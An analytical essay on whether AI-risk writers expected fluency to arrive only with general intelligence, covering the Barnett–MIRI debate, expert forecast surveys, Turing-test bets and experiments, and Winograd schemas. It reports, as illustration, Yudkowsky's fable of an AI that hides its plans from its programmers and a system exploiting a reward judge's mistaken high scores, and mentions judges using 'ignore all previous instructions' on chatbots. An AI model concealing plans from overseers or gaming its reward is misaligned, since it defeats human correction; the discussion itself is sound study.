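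The comparison with the phone call is useful but a bit unfair, because GPT-4 can judge millions of outcomes while a developer trains an AI, and a stranger on the phone can't. Barnett had this sort of use in mind when he said that a good judge of outcomes could provide the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by making behaviour that scores well more likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, asked what goal the trained system would end up with. It might aim for outcomes that are good for people, or only for high scores from the judge. The difference would show up if the system found a harmful piece of text to which the judge mistakenly gave a high score. Barnett agreed that better judgement leaves this hard problem unsolved.

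Soares said Barnett had misunderstood his past arguments. He quoted the abstract of his value-learning paper, where he had written that a machine clever enough to understand what its designers meant "would not necessarily act as intended". He offered this as evidence that he was not rewriting his views in hindsight. It is good evidence because the paper came out years before GPT-3.

Soares also thought that Barnett was testing the wrong skill. In his view, it was easy to work out that you should call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but hard to identify concepts that would still be good to pursue if a very powerful system pursued them as hard as it could. Barnett asked for a prediction of something that people can do and AI would not be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent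 machines ought to do. He did not expect the models of the next few years to come up with anything like the indirect proposals that risk writers have since invented, such as having an AI work out what people would want if they knew more. This would test originality more than values, and ordinary chatbots cannot take the test because their training text includes the proposals.

Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one by one. He did not think MIRI had ever seen a function that anyone could query as an important part of the problem, since an AI could already ask a human. Another commenter insisted Yudkowsky had very clearly expected AI to grasp human concepts only around the time it became superintelligent. In reply, Bensinger imagined someone going back to 2008 and telling Yudkowsky that machines would master much of language years before superintelligence. He was pretty sure Yudkowsky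 would not have said this solved a major part of the problem.

Bensinger also conceded that parts of his 2013 essay, which he wrote before he worked at MIRI, were false or confusingly written. He recalled that in 2014 MIRI had used "value specification" to name a "smallish but nontrivial" part of the problem. So MIRI did see some difficulty in it, though less than Barnett's post suggested.

One of Bensinger's best pieces of evidence was a fable from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2016. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and at first it makes people happy. After an upgrade, it asks the programmers whether it can produce smiles by injecting people with heroin. They forbid this, and it later works out that it should hide its plans from them. The AI speaks English and can predict what the programmers will think of its ideas, but neither ability makes it safe. This supports Bensinger's point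 that MIRI's case did not depend on AI being bad at language.

Yudkowsky introduces the machine in his fable as an artificial general intelligence, which speaks fluent English because it can already do nearly everything else. No machine in the story is fluent but too weak to threaten anybody, as GPT-3 was in 2020. The fable is good evidence that Yudkowsky never thought understanding was the hard part, and also weak evidence that he pictured understanding and general intelligence arriving together.

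A machine that becomes fluent early also has uses that the fable leaves out. Bensinger had asked for concrete ways that good language skills would help with safety, and one commenter suggested forcing a system to reason in text that people can read. Another thought the real surprise of GPT-4 was that a system clearly below human level could be fluent, recall facts and reason a little. Once we accept that, the commenter wrote, little is left to explain, because fluency and knowledge are enough to tell right from wrong about as well as an average person. On this account, what Barnett had noticed followed from the ordering claim being false.

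A year later, Barnett said his language had been careless and had invited misreading, but he didn't change his mind. He restated his point as a claim about behaviour, saying that language models usually do what the user meant and don't follow instructions to a literal extreme. Another participant, reviewing the post, remembered things much as Barnett had guessed, writing that in 2007 "we" knew a superintelligence could extract human values from what it learned, but that this was no help because it would kill everyone. The reviewer also complained that Yudkowsky had added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* denying the obvious reading of it.

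The review fairly points out that someone who reads an essay carefully today may know what it says better than its author, who is partly relying on memory. But the author's account of what he thought and his readers' account of what they took from the essay can both be true, so he may honestly insist that he never meant what most of them learned from him.

MIRI's conclusions did not change. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the answer to the question *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* is that you cannot "jumble together a bunch of English-language words" and get good drives for a superintelligence. If their case for danger had depended on machines learning language late, GPT-4 should have weakened it noticeably. Stubbornness could also explain why they kept their conclusions,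 but the abstract of Soares's paper shows that the other argument was there from the start.

### Why they did not watch text predictors

The dispute with Barnett was about goals, not about why risk writers paid so little attention to programs that predict text. The belief about language cannot fully explain that inattention, since Mahoney shared the belief's premise and worked on text prediction because of it.

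The belief had given people little reason for concern before fluent programs existed, but it could also make them overreact once those programs appeared, by suggesting that AGI was almost here. In the blog post *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023*, phylliidadev (2023) recalls seeing GPT-3 do very well at tasks that researchers had, shortly before, considered "AGI-complete". The blogger concluded that GPT-3 was most of the way to AGI, and later called this naive. The blogger writes that the models of 2023 could in theory do some jobs 80–90% of the time, but are hard to rely on because they pick up and drop goals, knowledge and personalities so freely.

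An obvious rival explanation for the surprise is that risk writers doubted neural networks. In a 2023 forum comment, Gwern Branwen, an essayist known for arguing that larger networks would keep getting more capable, wrote that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work. Yudkowsky's main objection was that nobody could see how they reached their answers, so they would be extremely hard to make safe. He got the timing wrong, as did Gwern and nearly everyone else on the forum who had looked into it. Gwern recalled that in 2008 even Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the field's great enthusiasts, had little to show beyond winning a contest on handwritten digits.

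Other forum users read Yudkowsky's old posts less kindly. In 2008 he had criticised the hope of reaching intelligence by building bigger networks without understanding how intelligence works. One reader thought he might have meant only networks that run some fixed procedure, not those that learn new procedures in training, as language models do. Another complained that this kind of writing is too vague to be wrong, so its defenders can find a correct prediction in it afterwards.

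Yudkowsky gave a further reason, unrelated to language, in his conversations with Ngo. He had long argued with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would improve suddenly or gradually. Yudkowsky said that when the argument began, the idea of making progress on a problem by using 10,000 specialised chips was unfamiliar. He thought his deepest mistake had been to let the audience that agreed with Hanson influence him. If he had been arguing with someone who expected faster progress, he might have talked about other things and had "a chance to be explicitly wrong" about them.

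Doubts about neural networks explain fairly well why risk writers paid little attention to text-writing programs around 2008, but not why they still paid little attention around 2016. Risk writers noticed AlphaGo at once in the spring of 2016, and Alexander built a scenario around computer Go. AlphaGo used neural networks, so the writers who noticed it but took no interest in programs that wrote text were not avoiding neural networks.

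The prestige of reinforcement learning better explains the surprise in this later period. AlphaGo had learned by playing against itself, and game-playing systems looked like the agents that risk writers worried about. Gwern's best example is Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, whom he considered the only person to have been right about the prospects and timing of deep learning. Legg had long expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. But according to Gwern, he expected it to come from combining reinforcement learning with ideas from neuroscience, and most of that research is now forgotten or abandoned. Legg had excellent reasons to look for the fastest route to AI and took computing power seriously, yet he did not pick text prediction. This is only Gwern's judgement, made after the outcome was known, but pessimism about AI does not easily explain Legg's case.

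Theories of ideal agents explain more about MIRI in particular. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one speaker says that the fastest route to AGI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but that anyone who put safety first from the outset would design something very different. This speaker expected machine learning to get there first and still saw a case for studying another kind of design. On that view there was little reason to follow any particular machine-learning method, whether it played Atari games or predicted the next word.

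This fits Yudkowsky's remark that he was not supposed to know what abilities would come before AGI, since a theory of ideal agents describes only the finished system. It also fits Barnett's recollection that around 2015 many people on LessWrong imagined programmers giving an AI a formal goal, perhaps written in Python or C++. A machine that learns what people want by reading what they write hardly figures in that picture. The 2013 discussion is better evidence than the later recollections because its participants did not yet know what would happen.

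There may also have been little evidence that people could have used to predict these abilities. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had been sceptical too, says in *On being wrong about AI* that even with hindsight he knows of no principle that should have led him to predict what happened. Nobody understands deep learning well enough to say which abilities will appear at which model size, so he changed his mind when he saw the evidence, during the pandemic, and went to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Even people who had already seen GPT-3 underestimated what came next. *Language models surprised us* recounts that in 2021 skilled forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022, but it scored 50%.

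Aaronson's explanation seems right for most of the period before 2018. The man who tried to write stories with Google in 2013 saw how bad text prediction was at the time. People with better access seem to have changed their minds sooner. Ngo remembered that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, was optimistic about language in the summer of 2018, before GPT-2 was released, though Ngo did not know how far OpenAI's internal work had progressed.

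Armstrong's case is the closest thing to a test of the belief's effect. He rejected the belief in 2013 and predicted fluent chatbots, but he expected them to be useful only for conversation, so his prediction gave nobody a reason to work on them. Rejecting the belief was not enough to make text predictors interesting. People also had to think that a program that learned to write would learn other things along the way, and few on any side did.

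The belief harmed risk writers' plans more than their choice of what to watch. They barely prepared for a period of several years in which anyone could talk to a fluent machine that was not yet dangerous, ask it what people value and read its reasoning. Yudkowsky told Patel that he had not thought enough about that period, and Bensinger's admission is about the same gap.

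## Expert forecasts of language tasks compared with forecasts of general AI

Writers on AI risk were a small group, and their recollections can't show how common the belief was among the people who built AI systems. Forecasts are a better guide, and since 2016 a series of surveys has asked AI researchers when they expect both language tasks and general AI to be achieved. Someone who thinks fluent language requires general intelligence should expect the two to arrive at about the same time, or general intelligence to arrive first.

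### What researchers expected in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 responded in May and June 2016, four years before GPT-3.

Each person saw a random selection of the questions, so only a few dozen people gave forecasts for any one task. Some estimated the years by which a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do the task. Others estimated the chance that a machine could do it within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Their main dates are the years when the average curve reaches 50%.

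For general AI, they asked when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The table compares the forecast date with those for four language tasks.

| Task | Years from 2016 to a 50% chance | Years before machines beat people at every task |
|---|---|---|
| Translate most kinds of text about as well as a bilingual amateur | 8 | 37 |
| Handle a bank's telephone enquiries as well as its staff do | 8.2 | 37 |
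| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | 9.6 | 35 |
| Write a story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 33 | 12 |
| Beat people at every task | 45 | – |

The researchers also gave machines a 10% chance of beating people at everything within nine years, which makes it possible to work out how much probability they put on the outcome that the ordering claim excludes. Let *T* be the number of years until machines translate as well as a bilingual amateur, and *G* the number of years until they beat people at every task. Then

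$$P(T\le 9<G)\ \ge\ P(T\le 9)-P(G\le 9)\ \ge\ 0.5-0.1=0.4$$

On average, respondents gave at least a 40% chance that within nine years machines would translate adequately but still not beat people at every task. If every respondent had believed that machines could not translate adequately before reaching general intelligence, taken here to mean beating people at every task, this figure would have been zero. A minority could still have believed this, because the figure is an average.

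Defenders of the belief can fairly object that beating people at everything is a much higher bar than general intelligence. A machine could do most intellectual tasks and still lose to a good surgeon or cost more than a clerk. Some of the researchers' other answers support the objection. They expected a machine to learn an unfamiliar computer game as fast as a human novice within about 12 years, which sounds like part of general intelligence. But they expected winning a top university mathematics contest to take about 34 years and publishable mathematical research about 43. Lowering the bar shrinks the gap between translation and general intelligence, perhaps to ten years or less, but nothing in the answers suggests that general intelligence would come first.

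The language tasks were also easier than adult conversation. None of them required open conversation on any subject, and the closest, telephone banking, covers only one. A researcher could have expected good translation by 2024 and still thought that an hour of open conversation needed general intelligence. But a machine that translates as well as a bilingual amateur would still have to get Bar-Hillel's example right, since any such amateur knows what sort of pen Little John's box was in. Yampolskiy's 2012 list of supposedly AI-complete problems included machine translation, but the average researcher four years later clearly did not think it was one.

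By contrast, the researchers expected a machine to write a bestseller in about 33 years, close to their forecast for the mathematics contest and 12 years before they expected machines to beat people at everything. Many of them may have thought that the best writing requires nearly every other human ability. However, only 27 people gave a forecast for this task, and a bestseller needs a plot and a sense of what readers want, as well as fluent prose.

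People in the risk writers' own circle produced these results. Grace and two co-authors, Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans, worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and the paper thanks Bostrom for inspiring the work. So from 2017, risk writers could read that machine-learning researchers expected competent translation and school essays decades before general AI. The survey asked when machines would do these things, not how, so it gave nobody a reason to single out text prediction.

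### How the forecasts moved

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions. The forecast date for general AI hardly changed at first, then changed a lot.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines beat people at every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
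| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 survey ran from June to August, two years after GPT-3 came out and a few months before ChatGPT. If researchers had considered GPT-3 fluent and thought that a fluent machine must be close to general intelligence, their forecast date for general AI should have moved earlier by then. It moved by only one year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out. Their forecast date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

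Forecasts for language tasks changed much less over the same period. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the average date moved one year earlier, though 11 tasks moved later. After trimming extreme answers from both years, Grace and colleagues found that the average fell by about 6 years for the bestseller, 2.7 for translation and 1.2 for the history essay. Only the bestseller's fall was statistically significant.

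Researchers may have seen a fluent program in 2023 and concluded that it could soon be adapted to do everything else, which is the reduction claim. That may be part of the explanation, but a task expected in eight years cannot move 13 years closer, while one expected in 37 years can. AI also made a great deal of other progress that year, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of fluency.

In 2023 the researchers still forecast a gap between language tasks and general AI. They thought six tasks would take more than ten years, including wiring a house, writing a good machine-learning paper and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Writing a bestseller was not among them, so its forecast date had moved from 2049 to about 2033 at the latest. That is at least 14 years before 2047, the new forecast date for machines that beat people at everything.

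Respondents to the same survey also predicted what the most advanced AI systems would be like in 2043. About 81% thought it likely or very likely that some would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics, although respondents as a group gave machines only an even chance of beating people at everything by 2047. While 82% thought it likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, the typical respondent gave less than even odds that any would take actions to gain power. These answers don't show whether respondents thought the goals would come from the fluency or from the way people built the systems.

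AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. The analysis covers 1,580 researchers, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. The response rate was 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The people closest to the newest language models therefore probably had less influence on the 2042 date than their numbers would suggest.

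### Wording and the missing referee

Small changes in wording shift these forecasts by many years. In 2023, respondents who gave a year for each probability put machines that outperform people at every task 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put them 34 years away, even though both formats collect the same information.

The forecasts for tasks and occupations differ even more. In 2016 the researchers expected the automation of all occupations to come 77 years after machines could beat people at every task, and in 2023 they expected a gap of 69 years. The gap is puzzling because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for it. Respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before the question about all occupations, which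 may have made full automation look harder.

Changing the wording of the question about general AI moved the forecast by 77 years, more than the 37-year gap between translation and general AI. But both versions of the question put general AI well after translation, and the researchers dated translation with the same two kinds of question and the same averaging. The result for translation also holds when respondents are split by region. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to beat people at everything in 30 years, against 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Thirty years is still far longer than the eight years forecast for translation. It is slightly less than the 33 years that respondents as a whole forecast for a bestseller, so I would not rely much on the gap between the bestseller and general AI.

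Definitions can also change between surveys. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that a different group reworded many of the questions, including the definition of general AI, for a 2019 follow-up. The 2019 answers are therefore a poor guide to how opinion changed between 2016 and 2022.

It is hard to say whether the 2016 forecasts came true, because the surveys have no one to judge when a task has become feasible. The organisers kept every original task in the questionnaire, whether or not they thought AI could already do it. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A task can therefore count as feasible even if nobody has built a system to do it.

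The history essay also had to get past plagiarism detectors. In 2016 that meant software that looks for copied passages, which a language model's original sentences would mostly escape. Some schools now use software that looks for machine writing, but by the 2016 standard, the essay forecast of 2026 looks a little late, since GPT-4 was scoring well on exams in dozens of subjects in 2023. The researchers did worse at predicting whether machines would master language or physical tasks first. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, two years before they expected adequate machine translation.

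### A bet that treats conversation as general intelligence

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules, which are far stricter than Turing's five minutes. Three judges each spend two hours in a typed conversation with each of four candidates, one computer and three people, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to meet two conditions:

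1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

Under the rules, a computer that meets both counts as having shown "human-level intelligence". Kurzweil and Kapor disagreed about when this would happen but agreed on what it would mean. The bet therefore has no separate outcome for a machine that can talk like an adult for two hours but cannot do most of what adults can do. If one appeared, Kurzweil would win, and the result would not show that the ordering claim had failed.

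Under one clause, the two men can change the rules if they find them inconsistent with Turing's intention of detecting human-level intelligence. A loser who thought the winning machine was merely fluent could argue that the test had missed its purpose, but he would need the other man to agree.

Kurzweil expected that reverse-engineering the human brain would let programs think as people do, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Such a program would gain fluent conversation and general intelligence together, because it would copy the source of both. The piece appeared after the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and did not claim victory. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

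The bet is still open. Language models have since passed shorter versions of the test, but not under the bet's rules. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the bet. In October 2025 the 525 people who had answered gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

### Metaculus's definitions of general AI

Metaculus also asks when the first general AI will appear, and its definitions give conversation a smaller role. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system to do all of the following:

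- pass a Turing test of the Loebner Prize kind
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentence puzzles like Bar-Hillel's box in the pen
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

A second question, about the first "general" AI, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. The system must also score highly on MMLU and on programming problems like those in job interviews, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

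Kurzweil and Kapor treat passing the Turing test as enough to show general intelligence, while the Metaculus question also requires an exam and a model car task. Those additions would be unnecessary if only a generally intelligent machine could pass the Turing test, which suggests that the question's writers had doubts about this.

The list also includes passing the Turing test, so by definition general AI cannot arrive before a machine can hold a conversation. According to the ordering claim, fluency cannot come before general AI either. Both can be true only if conversation is the last item on the list that machines pass, or if they pass it at the same time as the last one. This makes the ordering claim fairly easy to test, provided that somebody records when machines pass each item.

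Both of these questions were still open in mid-2026. In October 2025, Metaculus forecast that an AI would pass a long Turing test with informed, hostile judges in May 2029, with the middle half of the probability between November 2026 and October 2033. That implies less than a 75% chance of a pass before 2030, compared with the 85% chance forecasters gave Kurzweil of winning his bet. The forecasters probably expected the bet's judges to be easier to fool, though the two groups may simply have differed.

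## Experiments with the Turing test and Winograd schemas

In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus still expected it to be years before a machine passed a long Turing test with hostile judges. Shorter tests with friendlier judges have been run for decades, and programs that nobody considered intelligent did well in some of them.

### Chatbots before language models

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s to study conversation between people and computers. Weizenbaum (1966) describes how key words in the user's sentence trigger rules for producing a reply. If someone types "I am worried about my brother," the words "I am" trigger a rule that splits off the rest of the sentence. Other rules change "my" to "your" and put the result into a stock question, "How long have you been worried about your brother?" If the program finds no key word, it types something like "Please go on." ELIZA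 has no information about brothers or worry. Its role as a psychiatrist hides this, because a psychiatrist can reasonably answer almost any remark with a question.

Some users credited ELIZA with human qualities anyway, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. But fooling a casual user is much easier than passing a Turing test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Turing's interrogator knows one of the two partners is a machine, so the program has to convince an interrogator who is already suspicious, over many trials.

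The first Loebner contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Ten judges, who had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special knowledge of computing, held conversations at eight terminals and tried to work out which ones had a person at the other end. The organisers knew that the programs stood no chance in open conversation, so they let each one keep to a single topic, such as Burgundy wine or women's fashions. The winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, fooled five of the ten judges, according to a document hosted by the Computer History Museum. Weintraub had chosen the topic "whimsical conversation", which allowed judges to attribute any irrelevant reply to whimsy.

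Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat also dismissed it, telling *Discover* magazine that restricting the questions makes it harder to tell whether something is intelligent (Zimmer, 1992). Lenat was building Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia by hand, having people type ten million facts into a program. He expected to finish by 1994, and thought the program would then be able to learn by reading books and to converse, but no such program appeared that year.

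Ten judges are also too few to establish much. If a program fools five of them, the share of all judges it would fool could plausibly be anything from about 19% to 81%. The same problem affects the result of a 2014 competition in which the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges. With 30 judges, the plausible range was about 17% to 53%. The organisers declared a pass because Turing had predicted that interrogators would be wrong 30% of the time. Goostman's makers had presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, which excused its ignorance and odd English.

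Trials became much larger with language models. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time, but only 60% when the partner was a model. Because each player talked to only one partner at a time, a player who guessed "person" nearly every time would have missed nearly every machine. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine at once, so the judge can compare their answers and has to choose between them.

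### Jones and Bergen's three-party tests

The best evidence that machines can pass the Turing test comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who first circulated their results in 2025. The paper reports two experiments with the same design, one with 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and the other with 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Jones and Bergen preregistered both experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

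Each participant played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as the human being questioned. The judge saw a split screen like a messaging app, with a person on one side and a machine on the other. The judge could send each one messages of up to 300 characters, and after at most five minutes had to say which was human. The typical conversation had eight messages. The machines replied after a short delay so that judges could not identify them by their speed.

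Jones and Bergen tested three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. They also tested ELIZA as a check on the judges. A program passes if judges do no better than chance, which is how inattentive judges would do against any program. If the judges could spot ELIZA, they were at least trying.

Jones and Bergen gave every model a short prompt explaining that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also included useful background, such as recent news. They also tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with a longer version that described a young, introverted persona who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this version after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study, so the results reflect a good combination of model and prompt rather than a typical one.

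The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Online workers | Overall | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
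| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

Both models passed with the persona. Without it, the students could tell them from people. The online workers could not do so reliably, but this partly reflects the small number of games. GPT-4.5 without the persona won only 42% of its 76 games with the online workers, which still counted as indistinguishable because a shortfall that small could be luck in so few games. A small Turing test is therefore easier to pass than a large one. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half its games in both groups, so its pass doesn't depend on the small number of games.

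GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% is also strange, because it should have won about half the time if judges could not tell it from a person. There was some difference between its messages and people's, and the judges took it for a sign of humanity. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how well a partner matches the judge's idea of a person, and that GPT-4.5 matched it better than most of the real people did. They also think real people might have done as well if they had also been told to act like an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

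Language models can pick up differences that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two dialogues took place between two humans. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose correctly in about 78% of pairs. Fluency here depends on what ordinary readers can tell, so this result does not make the machines less fluent, but it means their dialogue is "indistinguishable" from human dialogue only to a particular group of judges at a particular time.

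### What the judges asked

Turing imagined questions about sonnets, sums and chess, but Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk. They asked about things like the witness's day or job in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and asked whether the witness was human in 19%.

Judges were most accurate when they used a less common approach, either typing something bizarre, such as random letters, or trying a trick like telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen can't say whether these approaches themselves worked or whether more skilful judges happened to use them. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least useful approaches, probably because the web is full of people describing experiences such as being in love.

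Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing style, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase. A witness not knowing something was one of the most reliable reasons for deciding it was human. A modern language model has to hide much of what it knows to pass as an ordinary person. For similar reasons, Turing's imaginary respondent paused for thirty seconds over a sum and got it wrong.

Judges who picked ELIZA as the human often did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Chatbots are now so polite that a crude program from the 1960s no longer resembles one. This explains the most awkward result in the table, that ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o despite being the less capable program.

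People often worry that five-minute tests give judges too little time, so Jones and Bergen ran a third preregistered experiment, with 205 online workers and fifteen-minute games. The typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games and LLaMa won 56% of its 151, while ELIZA's win rate fell to 17%. Tripling the time helped judges little, if at all, against the language models. Fifteen minutes is still far less than the two hours per witness that Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on for their bet.

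### Why two other experiments disagree

In the same year as Jones and Bergen's first results, Temtsin and colleagues published a paper reporting the opposite result, and they revised the paper in August 2026. One of them was Diane Proudfoot, who with Copeland had defended the Turing test against Block's look-up machine. The team thought earlier studies had not followed Turing's instructions faithfully, so they set up a three-player game that followed them as closely as possible. They tested GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, with no limit on the length of the conversation. Only one participant mistook the model for the human.

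They also ran a game in which a man pretends to be a woman. Turing introduced his test with this game, and asked whether an interrogator would be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. On this reading, a machine passes if it fools interrogators about as often as the man does, even if that is less than half the time. Jones and Bergen's humans only had to be themselves, which should be easier than pretending, so their comparison is if anything harder for the machine.

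A Finnish experiment had results consistent with Jones and Bergen's. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail because it would have been trained on much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Earlier research had also found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis had trouble passing as members of the majority.

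Thirty-six people completed the experiment. Each judge sent questions to a person and the model, saw both answers side by side and decided after each question which was human. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen sum this up in an identification ratio:

$$\text{IR}=\frac{\text{correct}-\text{incorrect}}{\text{correct}+\text{incorrect}+\text{undecided}}=\frac{17-16}{36}\approx 0.03$$

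The ratio would be 1 if every judge were right and about 0 if they were all guessing. The measured ratio of 0.03 is very close to guessing, but with only 36 judges the uncertainty is large. If Finnish judges in general could identify the model 60% of the time, about one in five experiments of this size would still find 17 or fewer of the 33 decided verdicts correct. The experiment also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to show that the judges could spot any machine at all.

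The pattern in the judges' mistakes is more convincing than their average. Sixteen people treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 decisions. They were right twice, wrong fifteen times and undecided six times. ChatGPT had written in a relaxed spoken style, while the humans had often used standard Finnish. In earlier experiments of this kind, where people imitated members of other groups, style was the most reliable way to detect an impostor. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, and better still when they tested known limits of language models, though this last result was only suggestive.

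The experiments differ in at least four ways that could account for the disagreement.

GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2. Jones and Bergen note that judges detected the machine more than 90% of the time in earlier three-party tests with older models, including the one by Temtsin and colleagues. In Jones and Bergen's own test, judges detected GPT-4o in 79% of games.

Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's pass rate by 37 points, from 36% to 73%, while the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 without a persona was only 15 points. Judges can recognize a model that answers like a helpful assistant, however capable it is. To keep their own prompting skill from affecting the result, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write its own prompt. The prompt told it to sound like an ordinary Finn who makes small slips, forgets details and avoids lists,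 which resembles Jones and Bergen's persona. Segersven and Henttonen also told the model to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped.

It is unclear whether longer conversations would expose a machine. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit. In another test, fifteen minutes did not expose GPT-5. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but participants spent most of that time waiting and typing, because each was also answering somebody else's questions. The average judge asked about five questions, so the games gave judges little evidence despite their length. Nobody has yet shown what happens when a determined judge questions a current model for an hour without a break.

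Jones and Bergen's student judges were better than their online workers at telling each machine from a human. This may be because the students shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about lunch spots, though they did better whichever approach they took. Judges who knew about language models or often used chatbots were not reliably more accurate. None of the experiments described here used trained or well-paid judges, who would probably do better.

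Differences in the model and the prompt probably explain most of the disagreement. This is partly a guess, since no one has run GPT-4.5 with its persona under the rules that Temtsin and colleagues used. If it is right, the two results are compatible, because the model that failed was older and had a less convincing persona than the one that passed.

The Turing test passes also cover only typed conversation among strangers. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time, so machines are easier to detect in speech. Segersven and a colleague had also tested a model on rock climbers. It knew the slang and facts of climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

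### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque thought the Turing test rewarded trickery, since a chatbot could do well by joking, changing the subject and dodging questions. In 2011 he proposed an exam designed to prevent this, which he developed with Leora Morgenstern and Ernest Davis. They named its questions Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in the early 1970s.

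Their best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too big." The question is what "it" refers to, and the answer is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. A proper schema has to meet these conditions:

1. The sentence mentions two things, and a pronoun could grammatically refer to either.
2. Changing one word reverses the answer.
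3. People find the answer obvious.
4. There is no cheap clue, such as a word that usually goes with only one of the two things.

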